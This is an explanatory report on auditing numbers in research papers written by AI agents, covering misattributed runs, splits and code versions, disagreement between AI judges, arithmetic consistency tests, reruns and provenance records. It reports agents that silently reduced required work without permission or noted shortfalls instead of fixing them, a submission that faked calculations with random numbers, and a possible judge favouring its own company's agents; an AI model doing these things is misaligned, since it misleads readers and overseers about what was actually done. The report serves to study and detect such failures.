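Ten pairs are too few for precise rates. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of defects found is 44 to 97 percent, and the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 31 percent. All ten experiments were follow-ups to the same paper. The auditors' task was easier than auditing a typical agent-written paper, because each experiment had a single main number and all the material fitted into one message.

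The auditors also disagreed about whether the program ran the experiment the plan described, which is the question closest to misattribution. Across the whole study, Cohen's kappa for pairs of auditors was between 0.09 and 0.32 on this question, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 on whether the evidence was valid. Kappa is often low when nearly all cases get the same answer, so these values don't prove that the auditors were guessing. But they are a reason to look at the individual verdicts as well as the majority.

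Kanke does not list the types of defect, so the test cannot show whether the auditors would notice a number from the wrong run or data split. Luo and colleagues' experiment cannot show this either, because none of its four faults is a misattributed number. Researchers could easily build a direct test from papers whose numbers people have already checked by hand. They could replace a mean test accuracy with the validation mean or the best seed's score from the same folder, leave everything else unchanged and count how often an auditor notices.

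### Code audits at a conference

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research papers written by AI, audited code from submissions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by the team behind one accepted paper, reports that the conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The team's paper was a borderline case that passed correctness checks and a code audit.

The published audits include several by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295, a system for discovering catalysts, gave the risk rating "critical". The program was supposed to validate materials with quantum-mechanical calculations, but it produced the formation energy by adding a random number to a fixed value. The submission also contained result files that its program could not reproduce.

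Missing results were a more common obstacle. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197, a simulation of agent societies, rates the risk as medium because the code seemed to work but the data needed to verify the results were missing. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213, on investment decisions for office buildings, lists a bug in the evaluation code and missing experimental outputs. Submission 53 included its survey responses and analysis code, and its *Audit Summary* rates the severity as low and concludes that the code appears to reproduce the reported statistics.

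The audit of submission 284 shows that an auditor's findings need checking too. The submission describes a system that writes fake papers and measures how often LLM reviewers accept them. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), its results folder held only a link to an outside website, and the submission had no code for calculating the reported acceptance rates. Claude Code correctly concluded that it could not verify numbers such as a 67 percent acceptance rate.

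But Claude Code also listed the program's calls to GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 as a critical problem, on the grounds that these models did not exist. OpenAI had released all four before the audit on 14 October 2025. Claude Code apparently relied on outdated training knowledge, since it described the models available "as of January 2025". Anyone who counted the critical findings without reading them would have held this mistaken one against the submission.

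These five audits report no number taken from the wrong run or split. For submissions 197, 213 and 284, the auditor lacked the results needed to find one. The audits also have no independent set of correct answers, so they cannot show what share of such errors Claude Code would catch.

### Two judges and different pass rates

Disagreement between two judges can reveal uncertainty even when no correct answers are available. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, regrade 30 of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*. The official judge was GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. Both used the same instructions, rubric and grading program. The sample contained three or four submissions from each agent, all with folders of at most 5 gigabytes.

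The second judge passed 12 submissions on integrity and the official judge passed six. Five submissions passed with both. On individual integrity questions, the judges agreed 81 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.38.

Random variation in each judge's answers probably doesn't explain most of this. In the full benchmark, the official judge's four gradings all agreed on 90 percent of the questions. The second judge graded only four of the 30 submissions more than once, and it repeated 98 to 100 percent of its answers on those.

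A modest difference in strictness can double the number of passes, because a submission fails if it fails a single integrity question. If the chance of passing each of 18 independent questions falls from 95 to 90 percent, the chance of passing them all falls from 40 to 15 percent. Because the pass rate is so sensitive to strictness, the share of questions passed is a better measure for comparing judges. On average, submissions passed 5.4 percentage points more of the questions under the second judge, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). The seven-to-one split among submissions with different verdicts is not significant by itself, since a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time.

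The comparison cannot show whether the model made the second judge more lenient, because the software around the model also changed, including the rules about which files the judge could open. A judge that cannot open a log will not find a contradiction in it, so restricted access could look like leniency with either model. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run both models in both software environments with the same file access. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also did not have people settle the 438 answers on which the judges differed, so it is unknown which judge was more often right.

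Each judge also came from a company whose agents it was grading, which raises the possibility that it favoured them.

| Agents graded | Submissions | Integrity questions failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Measured by the percentage-point drop in failure rate, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. In relative terms, the failure rate fell more for OpenAI's agents (63 percent) than for Anthropic's (51 percent). The differences between the groups are not statistically significant, so the data neither show favouritism nor rule it out. Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first, so favouritism by the official judge, an OpenAI model, is unlikely to be the only reason it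 gave those agents high marks.

### Why the judge and the checker disagree about Claude Opus 5.5

On the eight submissions that the rule-based checker could process, Claude Opus 5.5, working as a research agent, passed 93 percent of the official judge's integrity questions, about as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the checker certified only 14 percent of Claude's numbers, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

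Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge mostly examines headline numbers, which Claude Opus 5.5 reports correctly, while many of its other numbers are hard to trace. The rubric has only two or three questions per submission on whether numbers are traceable, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 14 percent of them. The six agents that never passed the integrity rubric failed 39 to 58 percent. A judge that mostly examines headline numbers would give good marks to an agent that is careful with its main results but careless elsewhere.

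Another explanation is that most of the numbers are right but the checker cannot match them to the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues doubt that the format is the cause, because 99 percent of the agent's values occur somewhere in its result files. They add that the checker certifies similar shares of its numbers in text and in tables as it does for the other non-OpenAI agents. Neither observation is conclusive, because a value's presence in the files is weak evidence of its source, and the other agents may also use wording that the checker cannot match to their file names.

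The agent may also calculate many numbers while writing and not save them. A judge can repeat the arithmetic and accept the result, but the checker has no correct entry to find. The researchers read 14 uncertified claims by hand and found both unsaved values of this kind and traceable values in sentences crowded with numbers. This supports more than one explanation, but 14 claims are too few to show how much each contributes.

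The certified share alone doesn't determine how many of the agent's numbers are traceable. If the checker finds 34 percent of this agent's traceable numbers, as it did across the agents in the second labelling round, and 92 percent of its certificates are correct, about 37 percent of the numbers are traceable. If it finds only 14 percent of the traceable ones, about 90 percent of the numbers are traceable. A small hand-labelled sample could distinguish these cases. If annotators checked 20 claims drawn at random from several of the agent's papers, they should be able to trace about seven in the first case and 18 in the second.

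## Checking seeds, settings, data splits and code versions by recomputation

In the constructed example, an agent reports a mean test accuracy of X% over five seeds, and only X = 81.5 is correct. The rule-based checker accepts 81.5, 82.6 and 83.7, and a language model that sees only the matching entries cannot tell that the other two are wrong. An auditor with the whole project folder can check each condition separately against a different file.

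| Condition | Files the auditor needs | What a mismatch proves | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | one score per seed | the number is not the stated average of these scores | whether the scores belong to the right settings, split and code |
| Configuration | launch command, settings printed in the log | the run used other settings than the paper states | settings that the paper does not mention |
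| Split | evaluation code, data files, saved predictions | the score comes from other examples | whether the test scores influenced earlier choices |
| Code version | logs with start times, commit history | the run started before or after a given change | changes that the agent never committed |

Reruns should come last, because they cost the most and often settle less than a look at the launch command.

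### Recomputing the average

Run A's test accuracies are 81.2, 80.4, 84.3, 79.9 and 81.7 percent. The auditor computes the usual summary statistics and checks whether any of them matches the number printed in the paper.

| Summary of the five scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 81.5 |
| Median | 81.2 |
| Highest | 84.3 |
| Mean without the lowest | 81.9 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.8 |

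If the paper gives 84.3 as the mean, this check is enough to reject it. The printed spread needs checking too, because an agent may mislabel the standard error of the mean as the standard deviation. With five runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √5, so if the 0.8 in "81.5 ± 0.8" is mislabeled this way, the method looks more than twice as stable as it is.

An agent may also have left out a seed. Without the lowest score, the mean rises to 81.9 and equals the baseline. The auditor can look for omissions by averaging every subset of the seeds, but a match is weak evidence. Five scores have 31 subsets, whose averages take about 20 different values when rounded to one decimal place, so many wrong numbers will match one of them by chance. For example, the validation mean, 83.0, is also the average of Run A's two best test scores, so an auditor who stopped at that match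 would conclude that the agent had left out seeds when it had actually reported the wrong split.

### Finding the settings that the run used

A configuration file does not always contain the settings of a run. Programs usually start with default values in the code, replace some of them with values from a configuration file, and then apply any options in the command that launched the run. Suppose the learning rates in the example were these:

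| Source of the learning rate | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Default in the code | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Configuration file | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Launch command | none | 0.003 |
| Value used | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

The paper states a learning rate of 0.0003. An auditor who opens only the configuration file finds this value for both runs and accepts Run B's 82.6. The auditor can find the error by checking the launch command. If the agent did not save the command, the log may still contain the learning rate, since many training programs print their settings at the start.

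Settings also need comparing with what the program did. The paper that claimed 400 training passes instead of 320 could easily have the same wrong figure in its configuration file, because training can stop early. The last step number in the log is better evidence.

Evaluation settings can matter as much as training settings. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model on a larger model's solutions to maths problems. The smaller model picked up the larger one's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5 percent to as much as 65.3 percent. Its overall accuracy fell from 55.0 to 54.6 percent, but its accuracy on the answers it finished rose from 65.6 to 84.5 percent. The second comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the model may finish easy problems more often. Still, a reader who doesn't know the length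 limit can't tell whether the model got worse at maths or ran out of space.

A mismatch in the settings may not have affected the result. To find out, an auditor can correct one setting at a time and retrain, but this can miss mismatches that matter only in combination. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent that tunes the training of spacecraft controllers. The agent changed nine settings for a controller that steers one spacecraft to another. Resetting four of these to their defaults one at a time had no clear effect, but resetting all four together raised the average miss distance from 0.101 to 0.192 metres.

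### Tracing a score to its data file

To check the split, the auditor starts at the line of code that printed the score, finds the dataset that the program passed to it, and then finds the file that dataset came from. Names are poor evidence, since a variable called "test_set" may hold the validation data because the agent reused an earlier script. In the example, counting the rows is enough, because a file with 500 rows is the validation set, whatever its name. If two splits have the same size, the auditor has to compare their contents.

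The program may also skip part of the file. Many programs evaluate examples in batches, and some drop the last batch if it is incomplete. With batches of 64, such a program would score only 960 of the 1,000 test examples.

Saved predictions are the best evidence. If the agent stored the predicted label for every example, the auditor can count how many match the true labels. For Run A's third seed, the count should be 843 out of 1,000, which would also confirm that the metric is accuracy. If the predictions are missing but the trained model survives, the auditor can run it on both splits and see which one gives the reported score.

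### Scores that a data split cannot produce

Even without code or predictions, the auditor can test whether a printed score is arithmetically possible. Brown and Heathers (2016) developed the method in *The GRIM test* for psychology, where people often answer questions on a scale of whole numbers. Suppose 28 people rate a statement from 1 to 7 and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so a mean of 5.19 is impossible.

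Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles. They could apply the test to 71 of them, and 36 of these contained at least one impossible mean. They requested the data for 21 articles, received nine datasets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each case.

Accuracy suits this test because it is also based on a whole number, the count of correct answers. If N is the number of examples and k the number of runs in the average, the possible accuracies are separated by

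step = 100% ÷ (N × k)

| Score | Step between possible values (points) |
|---|---|
| One run on 500 validation examples | 0.2 |
| One run on 1,000 test examples | 0.1 |
| Mean of five runs on 500 examples | 0.04 |
| Mean of five runs on 1,000 examples | 0.02 |

A single run cannot score 84.3 percent on the 500-example validation set, because it would need 421.5 correct answers. With 421 it scores 84.2 percent, and with 422 it scores 84.4 percent. On the 1,000 test examples, 843 correct answers give exactly 84.3 percent.

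The test can also reveal a wrong number of seeds. Suppose the paper reports 81.53 percent as the mean of five test runs. That would require 4,076.5 correct answers in total. The nearest possible means are 81.52 and 81.54 percent, so the description must be wrong. The reported figure may be the mean of only three seeds, since Run A's second, third and fourth seeds average 81.53 percent in the per-seed file.

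The granularity test can rule out a split but cannot confirm one. The validation mean of 83.0 percent is also a possible test mean, because five runs on the test set could have 4,150 correct answers out of 5,000. Printing more decimals would not help, because the test set is exactly twice as large as the validation set and any validation accuracy is therefore also a possible test accuracy. For example, 415 out of 500 is the same share as 830 out of 1,000. The reverse is not true, since three of Run A's five test accuracies end in an odd digit and could not come from the validation set.

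Scores for individual seeds can contain clues that are lost in the mean. All five of Run A's validation accuracies end in an even digit. If they came from 1,000 examples, even and odd final digits would be about equally likely, and all five would be even only about 3 percent of the time. If a paper reports these scores as test accuracies, the auditor therefore has a reason to inspect the evaluation code.

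The test becomes less able to exclude values as the number of examples grows. For percentages with one decimal place, it can exclude values only if N × k is below 1,000. A mean over five runs on 1,000 examples therefore always passes at that precision. With 10,000 examples, even a single run's score must have three decimal places for the test to exclude any values.

Failing the test does not show which part of the description is wrong, and a correct description can also fail. Some programs calculate accuracy for each batch and then average the results. If the last batch is smaller than the others, this average may not correspond to a whole number of correct answers. The test also doesn't work for measures that aren't based on a count, such as training loss.

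scrutiny's *GRIMMER*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, describes an extension to standard deviations. It would be of little use in the example, because the possible standard deviations near Run A's 1.71 points lie only about 0.0015 points apart. Rounding to two decimals would hide any discrepancy.

### Checking several scores together

Papers often report several scores from the same predictions, and these constrain each other. In a task with two classes, all the common scores depend on how many examples of each class the model classified correctly. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, search for pairs of these counts that would produce all the reported scores.

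Their example has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, which allow about six million pairs of counts. Only two of those pairs match the paper's three scores, each reported to four decimals. If the auditor wrongly assumes 1,100 positive cases, no pair matches. Such a mismatch proves that either a score or the assumed experiment is wrong, but not which.

In *mlscorecheck*, Kovács and Fazekas (2023) provide software for such checks and describe what earlier versions found. The checks showed that more than 100 papers on detecting blood vessels in photographs of the retina were inconsistent in how they treated the circular area that the camera captures, so many of their scores were not comparable even though the papers used the same test images. The software can also detect a fault that produced overly optimistic results in 11 papers on predicting premature birth. Kovács and other researchers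 had previously found this fault by reprogramming all 11 methods.

These checks can miss the same errors as the simpler test. Fazekas and Kovács note that doubling all the counts leaves every score in their collection unchanged. If the validation set in the constructed example has half as many examples of each class as the test set, any combination of scores possible on the validation set is also possible on the test set. In that case, the auditor needs the evaluation code or the predictions.

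### Seeds scored on different problems

An average over seeds assumes that the agent scored all of them on the same examples. The auditor therefore has to count the examples for every seed, and human researchers can slip up here too. Xu and colleagues compared two ways for a language model to improve by training on its own solutions. In one, the model learns from solutions with the correct answer. In the other, it learns from solutions that agree with the majority of its attempts. For each method they calculated

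ratio = problems the model can no longer solve ÷ problems it has newly learned to solve

A ratio above 1 means that training destroyed more than it added. The first seed was scored on 1,163 problems but the other two on only 175, so a difference between seeds could have come from the choice of problems. The first seed's ratio was therefore recalculated using only the 175 shared problems.

| Training method | Seed 0, all 1,163 problems | Seed 0, shared 175 | Seed 1, shared 175 | Seed 2, shared 175 |
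|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.711 | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.455 |
| Majority answers | 0.607 | 0.550 | 1.526 | 1.333 |

Matching the problems changed the figures only slightly, and the main finding held. Majority answers still look better with the first seed and much worse with the other two. If the researchers had published only the mismatched figures, nobody could have known whether this reversal came from the seeds or the problems.

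Xu and colleagues could make the correction without new computation because they had saved the results for every problem. If they had saved only the three ratios, they would have had to rerun the evaluation. They recommend reporting at least three training seeds "scored on the same problems".

### Dating a run against the code

To check the code version, the auditor compares the start times in the logs with the commit history, which lists each saved version of the program and when the agent saved it. Suppose the agent in the example committed its bug fix at 14:10, and the logs show that Run C started at 11:30 and Run A at 15:05. These times suggest that only Run A used the corrected program, so 83.7 does not describe the current method.

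A run's starting time usually shows which code version it used, because a program normally loads its code when it starts. If Run C had taken four hours, its result file would have a timestamp later than the fix even though the old code produced it.

Whether a run started before or after a fix was committed is strong but not conclusive evidence of which code it used. Agents often edit a program, run it and commit the change only when it works, so a run that started shortly before the commit may already include the fix. A run can also start after the fix and still use old code, for example from a second copy of the folder, or reuse intermediate results that the old program saved. If the folder includes a transcript of the agent's session, the auditor can find the edit and compare its time with that of the launch command. The auditor doesn't need to infer the code version from timing if a log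 records it exactly.

### What a rerun can settle

If these records are missing, the auditor can run the program again. The most informative rerun uses the same code, settings, data and seeds. If the current program reproduces Run A's five scores exactly, the reported 83.7 cannot be their mean.

However, many replays are not exact. Agents in Prime Intellect's experiment noticed small differences when they repeated training with the same seed, and even testing an unchanged model can give different answers. Xu and colleagues had an untrained language model solve 200 problems twice, choosing the most likely continuation each time. Nine answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 1.5 points. Most of the variation came from the server processing several requests together. In a separate test, 16 answers switched between right and wrong when the server received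 64 requests at once, and four did when it received one at a time. An auditor should therefore replay one run twice before treating a small discrepancy as a sign of different code.

Some training methods are far less stable than this. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, three runs used the same settings and the same training problems in the same order, but different seeds. After the first round of training, the models solved 20.8, 0 and 29.5 percent of the test problems. A single rerun of such an experiment could neither confirm nor refute any plausible number.

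If exact replay is impossible, the auditor has to compare averages. Runs A and C differ by 2.2 points. With five seeds each and Run A's standard deviation of 1.7 points for both, the standard error of the difference is

1.7 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.08 points

The gap is therefore about 2.0 standard errors, but a standard t-test with ten runs requires 2.31 for significance at the 5 percent level. Even if the bug does change the accuracy by 2.2 points, a comparison of this size would detect it only about 43 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 11 seeds per version. Run B differs from Run A by only 1.1 points, and detecting a gap that small would take about 40 seeds per configuration at the same spread. The auditor can answer the question without any training by reading Run B's launch command.

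Using the same seeds for both versions can make the comparison more precise. If the same order of training examples helps both versions, much of the luck cancels out when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. With n seeds, a standard deviation s and a correlation r between the two versions' scores, the standard error becomes

s × √(2 × (1 − r) ÷ n)

| Comparison with five seeds per version | Standard error (points) | 2.2 points in standard errors | Needed for significance |
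|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 1.08 | 2.0 | 2.31 |
| Same seeds, correlation 0 | 1.08 | 2.0 | 2.78 |
| Same seeds, correlation 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.9 | 2.78 |
| Same seeds, correlation 0.8 | 0.48 | 4.5 | 2.78 |

The required number of standard errors is higher with shared seeds because the test uses only five differences. Pairing therefore helps only if the correlation between the scores is high enough, at least about 0.47 in this example. The actual correlation may be much lower if the bug fix changes how many random numbers the program draws, because the same seed then no longer produces the same choices. Run C's individual scores are lost, so the auditor would also have to restore the old code and rerun it with all five seeds.

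Auditors can also pair results by problem instead of by seed. Xu and colleagues counted the problems on which each of two training methods brought a clear improvement. Only one method did so on 21 of the problems, and it was the same method on 19 of them. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.00022, compared with 0.0015 for an unpaired test. Pairing does not explain the whole difference, because the unpaired test also used different sets of problems for the two methods.

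A rerun will not reveal a wrong split if the code itself is at fault. Code that evaluates the validation set and prints "test accuracy" will do the same again, and the matching result may give the auditor false confidence. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jain and Linares measure how often reruns expose a wrong configuration or an old code version.

### Reporting the reruns instead of the best run

Research agents can also rerun their own results before they write the paper. Jain and Linares built this into their system, which uses an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent changes the settings of a training program and tries each configuration with one seed. When the search ends, the system reconstructs each experiment's full settings from its log, merges entries that differ only in the seed, and reruns the leading candidates with new seeds. The headline result is the mean of ten such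 reruns.

In the second of their two tasks, a controller has to dock a spacecraft without entering a forbidden zone. Its score combines the final distance from the target with a penalty for violations, so lower is better. The best single run scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A configuration with a wider neural network averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and became the official result.

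The scores 0.33 and 0.38 belong to different configurations, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that the reruns made the result only slightly worse. The first configuration's average is nearly twice its best score. The paper explains this, but elsewhere it describes 0.38 as the result of rerunning "the agent's best configuration", which could cause the same confusion. Readers need the network width beside each number to see that the comparison is invalid.

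Choosing the configuration with the best average over the ten seeds is still selection, but it hardly matters here because the averages differ by 0.23 and their standard errors are about 0.08 and 0.02.

The system discards a rerun if its lowest training loss is more than twice that of the original run, to exclude runs that were short of computing power. This rule could also remove seeds with which the method trains badly, and so make the average look better. An auditor should check how many reruns the system discarded and why.

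The design also limits what can go wrong. The agent can change only a fixed list of settings and cannot edit the data, the evaluation code or the simulated physics, so an auditor needs to check these only once for the whole project. When an agent rewrites its own evaluation code, the auditor has to repeat the check for every run that the paper cites.

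## Records that tie each number to its run

Recomputation works only if the agent kept its launch commands, logs and predictions, and the auditor has to repeat the work for every number. When a program saves a score, it could also record the seed, settings, data file and code version, which are all available at that point. If the paper then linked each number to its saved score, an auditor could settle most of the questions in the constructed example by comparing a few fields.

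### What existing tools record

Yin and colleagues recommend reusing existing software for keeping such records. Two of the tools in the table are standards. W3C PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium, is a vocabulary for describing where data came from, and RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files.

| Tool | What it records | What it could show in the constructed example |
|---|---|---|
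| Version control (git, or DVC for data) | saved versions of files and the changes between them | when the agent committed the bug fix |
| Experiment tracker (MLflow, Weights & Biases) | settings, scores and output files of each run | Run B had a learning rate of 0.003 and a mean of 82.6% |
| Tracing software (LangSmith, Langfuse) | every call to a language model or tool | which call wrote the sentence with 82.6 |
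| W3C PROV | which activity turned which inputs into which outputs | the agent made the paper from a draft and some result files |
| RO-Crate | a package of files with descriptions | the paper, code and results belong together |

An auditor who searches the tracker for 82.6 will find Run B and can compare its learning rate with the one in the paper. But if several runs have the same score, the auditor has to guess which one the agent meant. None of the five tools automatically links the sentence to a particular score.

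An agent could add the link itself, for example by putting a run's identifier in a commit message or a tracker tag. Yin and colleagues object that such conventions are local and fragile, so two teams could log every model call and still be unable to exchange records that answer the same question about a claim. Recording where a sentence came from is also not enough, because it can come from an earlier draft and have no support in the data.

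### A trace with claims as objects

Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory propose a common format for these links, a log that software can add entries to but not remove them from. Every claim and every version of a program, result table or draft gets its own identifier. The log also records each step that turns one object into another, and these steps together form an object's lineage.

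A claim can refer to several pieces of evidence. For each piece, a binding records the field that the agent or a program read, the value found there and how that value bears on the claim. A verification record gives a checker's verdict and version. If a later checker reaches a different verdict, it adds that verdict and keeps the first.

Their worked example is a paper that reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. The trace has six entries:

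1. The experiment log, with an identifier, the address of its table of scores and a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone edits the file).
2. The draft of the paper, with its own identifier and hash.
3. The extraction step, in which a program takes the claim from the draft.
4. The claim, with its text, a reference to the experiment log and a binding to one row and value in the table.
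5. The verification step, in which a program compares the claim with the log.
6. The verdict "unsupported", with the reason "evidence mismatch" and both values.

A reviewer can list all claims with this verdict and trace each one to its draft without reading the agent's model calls. The format also requires every final claim to have a binding, a failed check or an "unsupported" status, so numbers without a source are easy to find.

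However, a misattributed number can match its evidence exactly, unlike the claim in the example, which contradicts its evidence. If the agent binds 82.6 to Run B's test mean, the checker would not reject the claim, because the error is in the fourth entry, where the agent chose the wrong evidence.

### A record that would expose Run B and Run C

The format's minimum fields would not reveal this error. They include a run identifier, but Yin and colleagues use "run" for an agent's whole process, so Runs A, B and C could all share one identifier. The format does not require the learning rate, split or seeds, though the files that the trace points to may contain them.

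*Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for software that helps people write scientific papers, calls for linking every reported number to its code version, data hash, seed, environment, logs and outputs. It defines these fields only conceptually and provides no machine-readable format or program to check them.

The table below shows a record that would be sufficient for the constructed example. The hashes and commit names are invented, and Run C is assumed to have used the stated learning rate.

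| Field | Conditions in the paper | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate used | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Hash of the data file | 7c1e (test set) | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Seeds | five | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | missing |
| Code commit | e90b (after the bug fix) | e90b | e90b | 41da |
| Mean accuracy | X | 81.5% | 82.6% | 83.7% |

A checker with this record should compare the conditions before the value. It would reject 82.6 because the learning rate doesn't match and 83.7 because the code commit doesn't match. It would also reject Run A's validation mean, which comes from a data file with a different hash, and the best seed's 84.3, which comes from one seed instead of five.

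The training program should write the fields in each run's record, because an agent that fills them in afterwards can confuse two runs, as it can when writing the paper. The program should save the learning rate the run used, which can differ from the one in the configuration file. It should also save a hash of the code files along with the latest commit, because the commit may lack recent edits.

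The second column is harder to fill in, because a person or a language model has to find the conditions in the paper's text. If the paper doesn't mention the learning rate, that field stays empty and Run B passes. The agent could avoid this by registering the conditions of its main comparison before it starts the runs.

Requiring the latest commit would also cause false alarms. If the agent corrected a plotting script after Run A, Run A's commit would be out of date even though 81.5 was still valid. The lineage in Yin and colleagues' format allows a more precise check. The trace would show that the bug fix replaced one version of the training program with another. Someone would still have to decide whether the bug affected the results. If it did, a new verification record could mark the old version's results as invalid, and a query could then find every claim that depends on Run C, including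 claims in later drafts.

The proposal is so far only a specification. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that nobody has built or evaluated its checker for comparing numbers with experiment logs. Yin and colleagues list the tests that remain, such as whether independent auditors can recover the evidence for each claim and whether reviewers identify unsupported claims faster with the trace. They want the trace compared with the best records already available, because almost any format would look good next to a disorganised folder.

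They also suggest saving effort by giving most objects only an identifier and a hash, and writing detailed bindings only for selected claims. This would remove much of the benefit for an auditor looking for misattributed numbers, since any number in a paper can be misattributed.

### Inserting values instead of retyping them

A simpler remedy is to have the agent write a placeholder for each number and let a script fill it in from a result file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend this and expect it to remove most of the misattribution they observed, but they did not test it. The agents they studied already inserted many values through macros, so comparing the error rates of inserted and typed numbers in those papers would be an easy first test.

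Inserting numbers directly from the result file prevents typing errors and some outdated numbers. If the agent fixes a bug, repeats the experiment and overwrites the old result file, an inserted 83.7 changes to 81.5, while a typed 83.7 stays the same. But the surrounding text doesn't change, so the paper may now report 81.5 alongside an old claim that the method beats the baseline's 81.9.

Placeholders do not prevent the agent from choosing the wrong source. If the agent mistakenly points one to Run B's file, the paper will show 82.6 every time the agent rebuilds it. Many of the errors that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, such as reporting the baseline's fidelity for the new method, could arise this way.

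Even then, the placeholder shows where the number came from. An auditor who sees that a reported error comes from an entry called "rel_l2_std" can tell it is a standard deviation. The name helps less in telling Run B from Run A, because their paths differ by only one letter.

A placeholder could instead describe the required result, such as the mean test accuracy over five seeds with a learning rate of 0.0003 and the current code. The script would search the run records and stop with an error unless exactly one batch of runs matched. In the example, only Run A matches. The script could also take the settings in the methods section from the same record as the score. If the agent then chose Run B, the paper would print a learning rate of 0.003 along with 82.6, so the number would be correctly labelled.

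In *ScientistOne*, the system tags each factual claim with its source before it writes any prose. A program confirms that the sources exist and that the main score matches the one from the selected solution. The system checks the claims again after writing the paper, because paraphrasing and rounding can introduce errors. It then removes the tags from the final text, so someone who has only the paper cannot use them to trace claims to their sources.

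### Records that agents fail to keep

Telling agents to keep good records is not enough. *Into the Unknown* required every number to trace to a log entry, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. The required items included training logs for each seed, a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, and a list of attempted work.

Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, met every completeness requirement. Eight of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions met at least 90 percent of the requirements, as did four of Claude Opus 5.5's and at most one from each of the other agents.

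The figure of 128 covers all required files and records, so it does not measure how many numbers an auditor could trace. The benchmark also did not test any agents without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. Most submissions had serious gaps even with it.

In 34 of the 64 session records that Lee and colleagues studied, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, the agent reduced the required work without permission. An agent that behaves this way may mention a missing log in the limitations section instead of fixing the problem.

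Software could be set to build the paper only when the records are complete, but that software needs checking too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the benchmark's completion check much more often failed to run for some Claude-based agents than for others.

Outside auditors usually have less to work with than the benchmark's complete folders. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public material for 24 systems that carry out at least one stage of research. Developers had released code for 20 of them and prompts for 17, and the developers of 16 had disclosed how they selected the reported results. Developers had released seeds or execution traces for only nine systems.

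The figure of nine probably overstates how many systems have traceable numbers, because a system was counted if it released a list of seeds, even if nothing connected the seeds to particular results. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code runs. One person labeled the systems from the full papers. A second person relabeled ten from their abstracts and agreed with the first on 90 percent of the labels for released material, but on only 60 percent of those for disclosed selection.

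Automated science was using machine-readable records two decades ago. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" programme, which ran yeast experiments at that time and logged its hypotheses and their provenance so that each claim could be audited. Its successor, Adam, made discoveries of its own in 2009. Those systems worked on narrow problems with a fixed procedure, whereas a language-model agent can create new programs and file names for each project.

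### Whether structured records reduce errors

Wang and colleagues' audit of XCIENTIST, their own research system, comes closest to a test. XCIENTIST writes a contract for each experiment that lists the baseline, the permitted changes and the files it must produce. Separate validators inspect the output before the next stage begins, and failed checks stay in the record.

Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other systems on three research tasks. They checked whether each system's completed experiments supported its conclusions. Added together, the three tasks give these counts:

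| System | Claims about experiments | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 |

The auditors found 5 percent of XCIENTIST's claims unverifiable, compared with 30 percent for the other three systems combined. Confirmed mismatches were also rarer (one in 137 claims, compared with six in 171), but seven mismatches in total are too few to rule out chance. There may be more mismatches among the unverifiable claims. EvoScientist had no confirmed mismatches, but the auditors could not verify almost a third of its claims.

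The audit cannot isolate the effect of the records, because the four systems also differ in how they plan, program and write. Each system made its own claims, and many were about the scope of a conclusion rather than a single number. XCIENTIST's developers conducted the audit themselves.

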